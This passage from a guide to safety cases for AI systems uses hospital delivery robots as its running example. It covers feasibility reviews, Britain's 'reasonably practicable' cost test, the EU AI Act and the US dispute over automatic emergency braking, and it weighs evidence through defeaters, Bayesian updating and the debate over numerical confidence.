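A lower threshold for contacts catches a real increase sooner but causes more false alarms. If the true average is three contacts per period, seven or more will occur by chance in about 3% of periods. With seven periods a year, a threshold of seven therefore gives one false alarm roughly every four years. If the true average doubles to six, the hospital still has only a 39% chance of reaching that threshold in any one period.

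Changes are quicker to detect in events that happen more often. Suppose the robots make 400 late stops per period, meaning stops within half a metre of a person. Random variation is about 20 either way, so an increase to 480 would be clear within one period. The hospital first has to check that late stops and contacts rise and fall together. Otherwise it may reduce late stops with little effect on injuries, because the robots keep hitting people they never detected and so never tried to stop for.

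A named person should also have the authority to act when an indicator crosses its threshold. Within a day or so, that person should decide whether to slow the robots, keep them out of certain corridors or take them out of service while the team investigates. Raising a threshold because the indicator keeps crossing it should require the same review as any other change to the safety case.

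## Feasibility reviews

If the robot's contacts with people exceed the hospital's threshold, someone will propose another control, and others will object that it costs too much or won't run on the robot's computer. In a feasibility review, the developers settle such disagreements for every control they have considered and record their reasons. The review has to support their claims that the controls they chose are practicable and the ones they rejected are not. The claims about rejected controls probably deserve more care, because after an accident people will ask about the control that was missing.

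### From a list to a decision

The developers first list every potential control, including those they expect to reject, so that a reader can tell a deliberate rejection from an oversight. They will find most of these controls by working through the causes in the hazard log. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some controls, such as more reliable components, reduce risk without relating to any particular cause, so the developers also need to look beyond the log.

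They then check whether each control is technically feasible. Suppose they are considering a control that runs three learned person detectors at once and stops the robot if any of them finds a person. They need to ask about:

- **Speed.** The three detectors take half a second to process an image. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 cm in that time, which is half the distance at which the laser scanner triggers the brakes.
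- **Computing power.** A faster computer would shorten the delay but drain the battery before the end of a shift.
- **Data.** Detectors trained on the same images tend to miss the same people, so each needs its own pictures of wheelchair users and crouching children.
- **Verification.** To show with 95% confidence that the combination misses fewer than one person in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 independent test images without a miss. At £2 an image, that is £60,000. If they collect fresh images for each of six software releases a year, so that nobody can tune the detectors to the test, they will spend £3.6 million over ten years.

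Bloomfield and colleagues warn that only a few controls on machine learning may be usable. One reason is the cost of verification. A laser scanner doesn't learn, so engineers can test it thoroughly once and repeat the tests only when they change it.

A feasibility review also considers the delay and lost function a control would cause. Halving the robots' speed, which the HAZOP team rejected, could delay medicine rounds, and late medicines can harm patients.

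A control can also create new hazards, which HSE tells its inspectors to treat in two ways. If the control moves some of the same risk onto somebody else, the developers subtract that risk from the control's benefit. For example, a robot that brakes hard to avoid a person in front may be hit by someone walking behind it. If the control creates a different hazard, such as a load of linen sliding onto somebody's foot, that hazard needs its own controls. The developers should drop the original control if the new risk, properly managed, would still be greater than the old one.

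Limits on use need the same check. ASEMS asks project managers whether several limits might interact to make a system less safe. For example, a hospital that keeps robots out of the main entrance during visiting hours and away from the operating theatres all day might crowd them into the one remaining corridor.

The results might look like this:

| Control | Technically feasible? | Cost over ten years and lost function | Conflicts and new hazards | Decision |
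|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service tunnels only | Tunnels reach 6 of 14 wards | £2.5 million to extend them | Waste trolleys use the same tunnels | Use for the six wards, do not extend |
| Linen deliveries at night | Yes | £60,000 in night pay | Corridors are darker | Accept |
| Half speed everywhere | Yes | Medicine rounds 40 minutes late (estimate) | Late medicines | Try for a week, then decide |
| Laser stops | Yes | £400,000 | Loads may slide, beds may be blocked | Accept if the cost test supports it |
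| Three person detectors | Not on the present computer | £3.6 million for test images alone | More false stops | Reject, reconsider with the next computer |
| Porters watching by video | Doubtful | £5.8 million | Delay in the video link | Reject for preventing collisions |
| Warning signs | Yes | £5,000 | None found | Accept as an addition |

The developers should keep the rejected rows and note beside each one what would justify reconsidering it. A computer twice as fast might be available in two years, and whoever is in charge then will want to know why the three detectors were rejected. For larger choices, ASEMS similarly recommends that a project develop a safety case for each option and keep the safety cases for the options it drops.

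If no control on the list is feasible, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a fundamental redesign, as well as the limited deployment described earlier.

### Why removal comes before warnings

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act follows much the same order of preference as ISO 14971, with safe design first and information for users last. A robot that stays in a service tunnel can't hit a visitor in a corridor, whatever its software does. If the robot uses the corridor, the laser scanner has to detect the visitor and stop the robot in time on every trip.

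The effect of a warning sign also depends on the visitor. Suppose 60% of visitors notice the sign, 80% of those understand it, and 70% of those remember it when a robot approaches. Only about a third of visitors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7) would then be influenced by the sign, and some of them would still step out at the wrong moment. Signs also do little for the many people in hospitals who are confused, asleep on a trolley or very young.

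Considering removal first also saves money. HSE accepts that a measure may be practicable in a new plant but not in an existing one, because retrofitting costs more and the existing plant has fewer years left to benefit. Moving a corridor is cheap while the building is still being designed. If the developers start with signs and leave the layout until last, the best option may no longer be practicable.

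### The British cost test

In Britain, the test for whether a control is reasonably practicable comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about securing the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and can leave a measure out only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Cost carries less weight as the risk increases.

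Under HSE's guidance, the hospital can count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a control, and any productivity it loses as a result, but it has to subtract any savings. It can't argue that it is short of money, because HSE ignores a company's size and finances so that everyone faces the same standard. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also excludes the cost of deluxe versions of a control and costs that fall on other people.

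Many decisions never need a calculation, because inspectors mostly compare what a company does with accepted good practice. When a decision does need one, it is difficult to say how far costs must exceed benefits before the disproportion is "gross". The courts have given no authoritative answer and HSE has no formula. HSE's cost-benefit guidance quotes rules of thumb that its nuclear directorate took from evidence to the 1987 Sizewell B inquiry. Costs could be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

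In the checklist's example of a severe but very unlikely accident, a chemical plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk over the plant's remaining 25 years is worth £9,283. HSE considers a factor above ten unlikely even for an accident this severe, so the company might have to spend up to ten times that amount, or about £93,000.

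### Laser stops at £400,000

Suppose the laser stops cost £400,000 over ten years and that, without them, the fleet would cause 0.2 serious injuries a year, each valued for illustration at £250,000. That is two injuries in ten years, or £500,000 of harm. The benefit of the stops is £500,000 multiplied by the fraction of these injuries they would prevent.

At the simulated effectiveness of 85%, the benefit is £425,000, which is more than the stops cost, so the hospital has to fit them whatever the factor. If the hospital had only service data as limited as those for the second beam, the reduction could be anywhere from 7% to 95%. At 7%, the benefit would be £35,000, and the stops would cost more than eleven times as much.

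If the hospital must accept costs up to three times the benefit, the stops are required when:

effectiveness ≥ £400,000 ÷ (3 × £500,000) ≈ 27%

| Highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit | Stops required at an effectiveness of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% or more |
| 2 | 40% or more |
| 3 | 27% or more |
| 10 | 8% or more |

Whether a control is judged feasible therefore depends on the evidence that it works. The hospital has to buy the stops if it has the simulation results, but with only the in-service data it can't tell whether it has to.

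The hospital also can't reject the stops just by quoting the 7%. Under Edwards, it has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, and the same data are consistent with a 95% reduction worth £475,000. To be cautious, a hospital should assume that the stops work poorly if it claims that its robots are safe with them, and that they work well if it claims that they aren't worth buying.

HSE's checklist applies this caution to all the inputs, some of which may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the best estimate of effectiveness were 20%, the stops would cost four times their benefit. That is only a third above a limit of three, which would not be a compelling reason to leave them out.

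The value assigned to an injury can matter even more. In 2003 prices, HSE valued a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200, close to the figure used here, and a "serious" injury, from which the person recovers within months, at £20,500. If the robots' two injuries were "serious" in this sense, the total harm would be £41,000, and even perfect stops would cost almost ten times their benefit. The hospital should check what its records mean by "serious" before debating the scanner.

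Discounting changes this example less. HSE lets companies discount future costs at 3.5% a year or more and future safety benefits at 1.5% or less. With both spread evenly over the ten years, the cost falls to about £333,000 and the benefit at 85% to about £392,000.

HSE requires a company to adopt the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, even if another option returns more per pound. Warning signs that cost £5,000 and prevented 10% of the harm would return £10 for every pound spent, compared with £1.06 for the stops, but the hospital couldn't choose them on that basis. A control that fails the test across the whole site may pass it in one place, so a hospital that can't justify stops on all 50 robots might still have to fit them to the ten that serve the orthopaedic wards.

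### "Practicable" and "technically feasible"

Other laws use different words, and the same laser stops might pass one test and fail another.

| Law | Wording | Who has to show what | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace safety law | "reasonably practicable" | The company must show that a measure it left out was grossly disproportionate | Yes, with a bias towards safety |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | "in as far as technically feasible" | The provider must reduce the risk and judge the rest acceptable | Disputed |
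| US vehicle safety law | "practicable" | The regulator must show that manufacturers can meet its standard | Yes |

Read literally, the EU wording makes no allowance for cost. If the robots counted as a high-risk system, their developer would have to fit the laser stops even at 7% effectiveness, because the stops are technically feasible. The draft was stricter and required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called that standard unworkable and argued for one based on reasonableness. Developers can nearly always do a little more testing, so "as far as possible" gives them no stopping point.

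The final text partly supports a softer reading. Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* argues for interpreting the Act through proportionality and ALARP, which would again allow developers to consider cost. But "reasonably" describes which risks the article covers, while "technically feasible" describes how far to reduce them. A strict reader can therefore accept that the article excludes some risks and still insist that cost is irrelevant for the rest.

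Developers must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, which are hard for an engineer to quantify. AI risk management probably had no generally acknowledged state of the art at that time, according to the same paper. Courts may take years to settle the question, partly because an amending regulation has deferred the dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

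American vehicle law makes the regulator, NHTSA, responsible for ensuring that its standards are practicable. NHTSA may still push technology forward by requiring systems that nobody has fully developed yet, so a finding that a standard is practicable can be a forecast. American law is also more lenient with small companies than HSE is. When a sports car maker that builds about 30 cars a year told NHTSA that it could not afford to develop automatic braking, the agency replied that it might qualify for a temporary hardship exemption.

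### The American dispute over emergency braking

In May 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Most new vehicles already had it, but the rule sets a much higher standard. In track tests, a vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule will prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

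Carmakers petitioned against the no-contact requirement, which their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued was impracticable. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which is in effect a feasibility review that also sets out the objections.

No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements. In its 2023 tests, one vehicle came close. It avoided contact in all but three of five tests with a braking vehicle ahead, and in those three it hit the other vehicle at about 5 km/h or less. It cost less than the average new car, and its manufacturer had not designed it to meet the rule. NHTSA also cited an IIHS test at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target every time rose from 10% to 56% in a single model year.

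The Alliance answered that one car passing some of the time does not show that a whole fleet can pass every time. Its concern about repeatability is reasonable, because a car that avoids contact in 99% of runs will fail at least one of 20 tests about 18% of the time if it gets one attempt at each. The petitioners asked for several attempts, such as five passes out of seven, or for permission to touch the target at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused both. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious injuries and one more death a year.

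The carmakers won one technical argument. They calculated that in a test where a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car, the permitted positioning errors could leave a narrow car only 0.15 seconds to react. NHTSA confirmed the calculation and changed the test.

The Alliance and NHTSA disagreed widely on cost. In a survey, the Alliance's members estimated it at $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA replied that the upper figure included head-up displays and lidar, a laser sensor, neither of which the rule requires. The agency had assumed that most cars needed only new software and 5% needed an extra radar. When it raised the share needing a radar to 50%, the benefits still far exceeded the costs. In the main estimate, the benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so they would still be larger even if the costs were several times higher than estimated.

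NHTSA's case is weakest on false braking, where a car brakes for something that isn't there and is hit from behind. The agency had too little data to estimate how often this would happen under the rule, so it assumed the same rate as in existing cars. More sensitive systems could plausibly brake by mistake more often, but the carmakers had no data showing an increase. The rule includes two tests for false braking, though NHTSA admits they can't cover every situation and relies on recalls for the rest.

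The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued over the automatic emergency braking standard in January 2025. Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), repeats the Alliance's earlier claim that the standard is "practically impossible with available technology", but says that carmakers support automatic emergency braking and have spent more than a billion dollars on it. The court paused the case in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule, and it was still paused in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

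On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that model year 2025 cars still have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA is also asking for evidence on false braking and on whether the rule is practicable. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

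The 2025 cars are a fair test of NHTSA's 2024 forecast and count against it, but they don't show that the standard is impossible to meet by 2029. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it's unclear whether the cars narrowly missed the standard or fell far short. Carmakers may also have had less reason to hurry while a lawsuit and a change of government made the deadline doubtful, and a feasibility finding of this kind depends partly on whether manufacturers expect to have to comply.

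### How reviews go wrong

The party that would pay for a control usually supplies the estimate of its cost, which may be too high. The Alliance surveyed its own members, and the hospital would probably ask the robots' manufacturer. A regulator's estimate can be too low, as NHTSA's might have been because it priced the cheapest design that it thought would comply. An independent engineer can help by pricing each part separately and removing anything the control doesn't need. The figures should be in writing. NHTSA relied partly on a meeting with Bosch, a parts supplier, to estimate how many cars needed new hardware. The Alliance disputed NHTSA's account of the meeting, and Bosch had to clarify in a letter.

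Estimates of lost function deserve the same suspicion. A week's trial at half speed would be a small burden on the hospital and would show whether medicine rounds really run 40 minutes late.

A control can also be missing from the list because nobody wanted to discuss it. Engineers tend to propose engineering controls and may overlook a simple limit on operating hours, such as the one a Texas school district asked Waymo to accept around school buses. The best check is what operators of similar systems do. The hospital could ask other hospitals, as well as warehouses and airports that run robots among people. HSE likewise uses its knowledge of alternative designs when it judges whether a company has done enough.

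Precedent can also refute a claim that something is impossible. The sports car maker told NHTSA that automatic braking would stall any car with a manual gearbox. NHTSA named three models on sale that had both features, including a Honda Civic.

A precedent has to be similar enough to the case under review, and people can disagree about whether it is. Volkswagen wanted drivers to be able to switch the braking off, and submitted data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe. Only 0.2% of them had their braking switched off more than ten times. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers are different, which may be true, but it offered no American data.

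Companies can also use cost analysis as an excuse to omit a measure that all competent companies already take. HSE does not accept this unless the company proves that its alternative is at least as effective. A calculation alone cannot show that a risk is ALARP or justify an intolerable risk. HSE adds that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good. Many AI systems still have little accepted good practice to follow, so their developers have to rely more on calculations, and errors in the inputs matter more.

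### Can a person do the job?

Having a porter monitor the robots is easy to list as a control but expensive to staff. If one porter can watch ten robots, a fleet of 50 needs five porters on duty for 16 hours a day. At £20 an hour, that costs £584,000 a year, or about £5.8 million over ten years, which is more than fourteen times the cost of the laser stops.

The porters would also have very little time to react. If somebody steps out one metre ahead of a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the robot reaches them in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, the porter has to notice the person on one of ten screens and press a button, and the video link adds a delay.

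The braking dispute offers some evidence that people can't always react in time, because both sides agreed on this while disagreeing about almost everything else. The sports car maker argued that people who drive manual cars pay closer attention and need only a warning. NHTSA replied that even attentive drivers sometimes don't have time to brake after a warning. The Alliance, which opposed the rule, said that a car might have to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian, and that a human driver following behind could not react that fast. Neither NHTSA nor the Alliance was studying people who supervise robots, but a remote porter is unlikely to react faster than a driver with a foot near the brake.

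Boredom is also a problem. Before the hospital fitted the second beam, the robots touched somebody about once every 3,300 operating hours. A porter watching ten robots for eight hours would see one contact in about 42 shifts, and would have to be paying attention at that moment. Before relying on porters to stop the robots, the hospital can test them by playing staged recordings into the video feed without warning and counting how often they press stop in time.

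People do better when they have longer to decide. In the emergency department trial of sepsis alerts, staff had hours to act, and those who saw the alerts gave antibiotics sooner. A remote porter could reasonably decide whether a robot stuck at a lift should turn back, or whether to reopen a corridor after a spill. One porter might be enough to handle those tasks for the whole fleet, at about £117,000 a year.

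## Judging and combining the evidence

The hospital now has minutes, simulation results, contact counts and a costed list of controls. Somebody has to judge how good each item is, and then whether together they justify letting the robots run.

### What makes one item good evidence

Suppose the brake engineer has run the wet-floor test that the HAZOP team wanted. In 20 stops at half speed in a freshly mopped corridor, the robot never needed more than 90 cm. The developers want the test report to support the claim that a robot on a wet floor stops before it touches a person who steps out of a doorway. A reviewer should check:

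- relevance to the exact claim: the engineer measured stopping distances, so the report gives no comfort about someone who steps out 80 cm ahead
- trustworthiness: a reader should be able to trace the 90 cm back to the raw recordings
- independence: the person who designed the brakes also tested them
- coverage: the engineer used one type of floor and an empty robot, and a loaded one will probably take longer to stop
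- recency: brakes wear, so the figure may already be too low
- version: the engineer tested software 3.2, and the fleet may since have moved to 3.4

Some of these gaps are quick to close. For example, repeating the stops with a full load and the current software would take an afternoon. Showing that the evidence is trustworthy takes more argument, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest basing that argument on good process, competent people, adequate security and tools that track which version of everything the team used. If one laboratory produces most of a project's evidence, the developers can argue once that its work is trustworthy instead of repeating the argument under every claim.

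Published safety cases for AI often don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, or how much it covers. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many omitted this information. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring during operation.

### What people accept as safety evidence

Safety standards require adequate evidence but are often vague, sometimes on purpose, about what counts as adequate. In *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014) collected 218 studies from eight industries and sorted the evidence in them into 49 types. Descriptions of hazard causes appear in 51% of the studies, as do risk analysis results. Review results appear in 17%, service history in 12% and simulation results in 11%.

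These percentages measure how often researchers mention a type of evidence, not how well it works. Nair and colleagues found that 72% of the studies had no validation with practitioners or real project data, and none reported a controlled experiment.

Their list has no type for feasibility reviews. The closest is a description of how to reduce each hazard, which need not explain why the developers rejected the alternatives. Service history is also narrower than it sounds. Nair and de la Vara's *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, an earlier version of the review, defines it as observation of the system before certification, so the hospital's count of contacts after launch would not fit.

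Lee and colleagues offer a more recent classification, designed for AI, with seven families of evidence:

| Family | Example for the robots | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Stopping tests with a dummy | Are the test conditions representative, and can someone repeat the test? |
| Comparative | Contacts per hour against porters with trolleys | Is the comparison fair, and is the difference bigger than chance? |
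| Model-based | Estimated injuries per year | Do the assumptions match real data, and how much does the answer depend on them? |
| Expert-derived | HAZOP minutes | Did the group have varied expertise and record its reasoning and doubts? |
| Formal | Proof that a stop signal always overrides a drive signal | Does the proof describe the software actually running? |
| Operational | Robot logs | Are the records recent, authentic and tied to a version? |
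| Mechanistic | Analysis of which image features trigger the person detector | No specific checks given |

Feasibility reviews also have no separate category here. They combine expert judgement with a cost model, so a reviewer would need to apply the checks for both.

### Which evidence supports which claim

The table below shows how each of the four kinds of evidence bears on each of the four claims about controls. Support is direct if the evidence records or measures the thing claimed, and indirect if it needs a further argument.

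| | All controls identified | Implemented | Effective | Practicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review minutes | Direct for the options discussed | None | Indirect: expert opinion | Indirect: expert opinion |
| Simulation results | Indirect: may reveal that a control fails and the list is too short | None | Indirect: measures the effect in a model | Indirect: may reveal delays or blocked corridors |
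| Feedback from service | Indirect: incidents may reveal a missing control | Direct if the logs record that the control is active | Direct if there is a fair comparison | Direct for controls in use, none for rejected ones |
| Feasibility reviews | Direct for the options listed | None | None: takes effectiveness as an input | Direct |

The implementation column is the weakest. Before launch, none of the four kinds of evidence can show that all 50 robots carry a working scanner at the right height. The hospital needs an inspection record for that. Nair and colleagues include inspection records among the 49 types of evidence in their review, but Adelard's short list omits them. Two kinds of evidence directly support the first column, but both cover only what people thought of.

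### Defeaters and how to answer them

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't establish it. A log of a robot continuing to drive without scanner data is a rebutting defeater for the claim that robots always stop when the data fail. The doubts below are only undercutting defeaters, because the claim could still be true.

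| Evidence | Reason to doubt it | Possible answer | Doubt that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes list the causes of late braking | The cleaning supervisor was absent | Hold another session with the supervisor | Causes that nobody at either session has come across |
| The simulated laser stop prevents 85% of hits | The simulator contains no glass | Test the scanner on real glass doors and add its misses to the simulator | Other surfaces that nobody has tested |
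| Contacts fell from 12 to three after the second beam | The 12 may reflect a run of bad luck | Use a longer history, or fit the beam in a random order across hospitals | Chance, to a known degree |
| The review rejects half speed because rounds would run 40 minutes late | One porter guessed the 40 minutes | Try half speed for a week | A week in June may not represent January |

Answering a defeater can change the claim. For example, once the developers add glass to the simulation, the laser stop's effectiveness may fall from 85% to 77%, and the safety case has to use the lower figure. The team can also decide that a defeater doesn't apply, or accept it as remaining doubt. If the hospital has one glass door in a wing that robots visit once a month, it might reasonably leave the door untested, provided someone with authority agrees and the safety case records the decision.

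Teams often record defeaters badly or not at all. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard card for each one. The card records what the doubt is, which claim it affects, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it arises, and how the team will deal with it. It also has a version, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

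The worked example is a drone that combines radio signals, radar and a camera to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can switch repeatedly between "avoid" and "ignore", as it did in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That should help with glare, but it does not address radar clutter or partly hidden aircraft, which are also listed on the card. The card's status is still open. A reader can quickly spot the mismatch because the problem and the remedy are on the same page.

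Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards but have not yet tested them in a user study. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its cards with minor doubts that it can easily answer and leaves out the serious ones. For example, a team could appear diligent by writing a card about the missing cleaning supervisor while leaving out the more serious doubt about the glass.

### Updating a belief

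Suppose the developers combine a review with a simulation before fitting the second laser beam, and conclude that there is a 70% chance it prevents 85% of contacts and a 30% chance it prevents only 30%. They then fit the beam and count three contacts in 40,000 hours. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that the earlier rate of 12 contacts per 40,000 hours is known exactly.

If the beam is 85% effective, the hospital should expect 1.8 contacts, and the probability of exactly three is 16.1%. If it is 30% effective, the hospital should expect 8.4, and the probability of three is 2.2%. Bayes' rule weights each probability by the earlier belief:

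0.7 × 0.161 ÷ (0.7 × 0.161 + 0.3 × 0.022) ≈ 94%

A sceptic who starts at 30% instead of 70% ends at about 76%. The same three contacts narrow the gap between the optimist and the sceptic from 40 percentage points to 18, but the two still disagree.

The result depends even more on the baseline. If 12 was an unlucky count and the true rate was six, the expected numbers become 0.9 and 4.2. Three contacts now favour the weaker beam, and the optimist's belief falls from 70% to 38%.

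The calculation also considers only two possibilities. A beam that prevents 60% of contacts would leave exactly three contacts about 15% of the time, nearly as often as one that prevents 85%. The 94% therefore means that 85% explains the result much better than 30% does, but the developers can't be 94% sure that the effectiveness is near 85%.

### When two lines of evidence share a flaw

Suppose the review and the simulation each have a 10% chance of being wrong about the same claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if the developers chose the simulated encounters from the reviewers' hazard list, and the list omits people on crutches, both can miss the same hazard. In the worst case, one is wrong whenever the other is, and the chance that both are wrong is still 10%.

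Partial overlap is nearly as damaging. If a shared flaw accounts for half of the 10% doubt about each piece of evidence, the combined doubt is about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% for independent evidence. The developers would gain more from looking for the shared flaw than from running another simulation based on the same list. They could ask a second team that hasn't seen the list to follow the robots for a day and write its own.

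Results within one set of tests can also depend on each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies a cautious form of Bayesian analysis to this problem. Failures increase the amount of testing needed to reach a given level of confidence, and consecutive failures increase it further. If three contacts happen on the same wet afternoon, the hospital should not treat them as three independent samples from the year.

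### Choosing the least favourable prior

The example with the second beam assumed a complete set of beliefs, which few experts have. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a more realistic example, in which an expert asserts 80% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of them gives the least favourable answer.

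Suppose the hospital's experts are 80% sure that the robots cause fewer than one serious injury per 10 million hours, and will assert nothing else. The hospital needs to show that the rate is below one per million. The least favourable beliefs put the 80% at exactly one per 10 million, the worst rate the statement allows. They put the other 20% just above one per million, because a robot that only just fails the requirement is the hardest to tell from one that passes. After n hours without a serious injury:

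confidence = 0.8e^(−an) ÷ (0.8e^(−an) + 0.2e^(−bn))

Here a is one per 10 million hours and b is one per million. Confidence reaches 95% after about 1.7 million hours, or six years of running the fleet. The rule of three required 3 million hours, or just over ten years, but its 95% describes how reliably the test would catch an unsafe robot, not how confident we can be that this robot is safe.

Most of the saving in hours comes from the experts being 80% sure. If they are only 50% sure, the hospital needs about 3.3 million hours, slightly more than under the rule of three. Experts tend to be overconfident about rare events, so the hospital should ask what their 80% is based on.

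A single serious injury would reduce the least favourable confidence to zero, because the experts' statement allows the 80% probability to be assigned to a rate of exactly zero, which the injury would disprove. To avoid this, the experts also have to state the lowest rate they find believable.

Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied a version of the method to driverless cars. They argue that prior knowledge can help substantially if a car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins. For example, if engineers could justify being 80% sure that a car's death rate is below a tenth of the human rate, the formula above would reduce the RAND study's requirement of 275 million miles without a death to about 159 million. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would still need more than seven years to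 drive that distance.

Software updates complicate the count. Zhao and colleagues also studied 51 months of Waymo's test data on how often human drivers took over. They used models that estimate how failures decline as developers fix faults, and concluded that such models could help plan further tests if their accuracy is checked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, describes a way to count safe operation before an update towards confidence in the updated software, if there are grounds to believe that the update was an improvement. The hospital would have to support that belief with its own evidence, such as results from rerunning the old tests on the new software.

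### The dispute over numerical confidence

A number for the whole safety case, such as "we are 97% confident that the robots are acceptably safe", would be convenient for whoever has to sign it. Researchers have proposed various ways to calculate confidence, several of them based on Bayesian statistics. But when Nair and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2012, they found that of the 105 studies with a method for assessing evidence, 68% used qualitative methods and only 10% used numerical ones.

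Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, researchers at NASA, are prominent critics of such calculations. They found that published techniques could give implausible results. They also objected that proponents usually offered an example with a sensible-looking answer instead of testing whether the technique led to better decisions.

In one technique that Nair and colleagues describe, an expert gives each item of evidence a weight, and a formula combines the weighted items into a total used to decide whether to accept the system. This could give a bad answer. Suppose the hospital has 20 equally weighted items and averages their scores. Nineteen score 100%, and one, a log of a robot driving on without scanner data, scores zero. The average is 95%, although the log disproves a claim that the whole case relies on. None of the validated studies in the review used this technique.

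Gohar and colleagues warn that people can also manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. A developer who needs 95% confidence and has 93% can raise a few expert estimates slightly, and no reviewer will be able to prove the new estimates wrong.

Supporters of numerical methods have reasonable replies. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, point out that a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. A year of trouble-free operation should make people somewhat more confident, and a purely qualitative case can reflect this only when experts periodically review it. Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers the complaint about invented inputs, because it uses only what experts are willing to assert. A manager who approves the robots without calculating a figure has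 still judged that the remaining doubt is small enough.

Bloomfield and colleagues take a middle position. They call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expect that, in many situations, a team will answer its defeaters until it judges that none remains a significant source of doubt. They reserve more sophisticated methods for specific properties such as reliability.

This division seems right for the hospital. Contacts and injuries can be counted, and calculating with those counts showed that the baseline mattered more than the developers' initial beliefs. Nobody can count the hazards missing from a list, so a percentage for its completeness would be a guess, and multiplying it by other percentages would only hide that.

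### Updating confidence during operation

Herd and Heinemann designed their method to react quickly to bad news. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to one, and uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate. In their demonstration, a learned detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty because the test images might not be representative.

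During simulated driving, a monitor checks the detector in groups of ten video frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The method adds each group's results to the earlier evidence, then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty for violations.

Suppose all 98 of a robot's stops have been good, giving a belief of 0.98, and then one of its next ten stops is late. Adding the new results to the old would reduce belief to 0.97. If a penalty proportional to the disbelief from the latest ten stops (1/12) is applied, belief falls to 0.89. Getting back to 0.98 would then take nearly 500 good stops in a row.

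Such a sharp fall is useful as an alarm, but 0.89 is not the probability that the claim is true. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating to get a faster response. They also assume the groups are independent, which is doubtful when one patch of fog can affect hundreds of frames. Their monitor has a list of every cone's position because the road is simulated. A real car has no such list, so it cannot count the cones it missed without another source of information.

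### When the evidence conflicts

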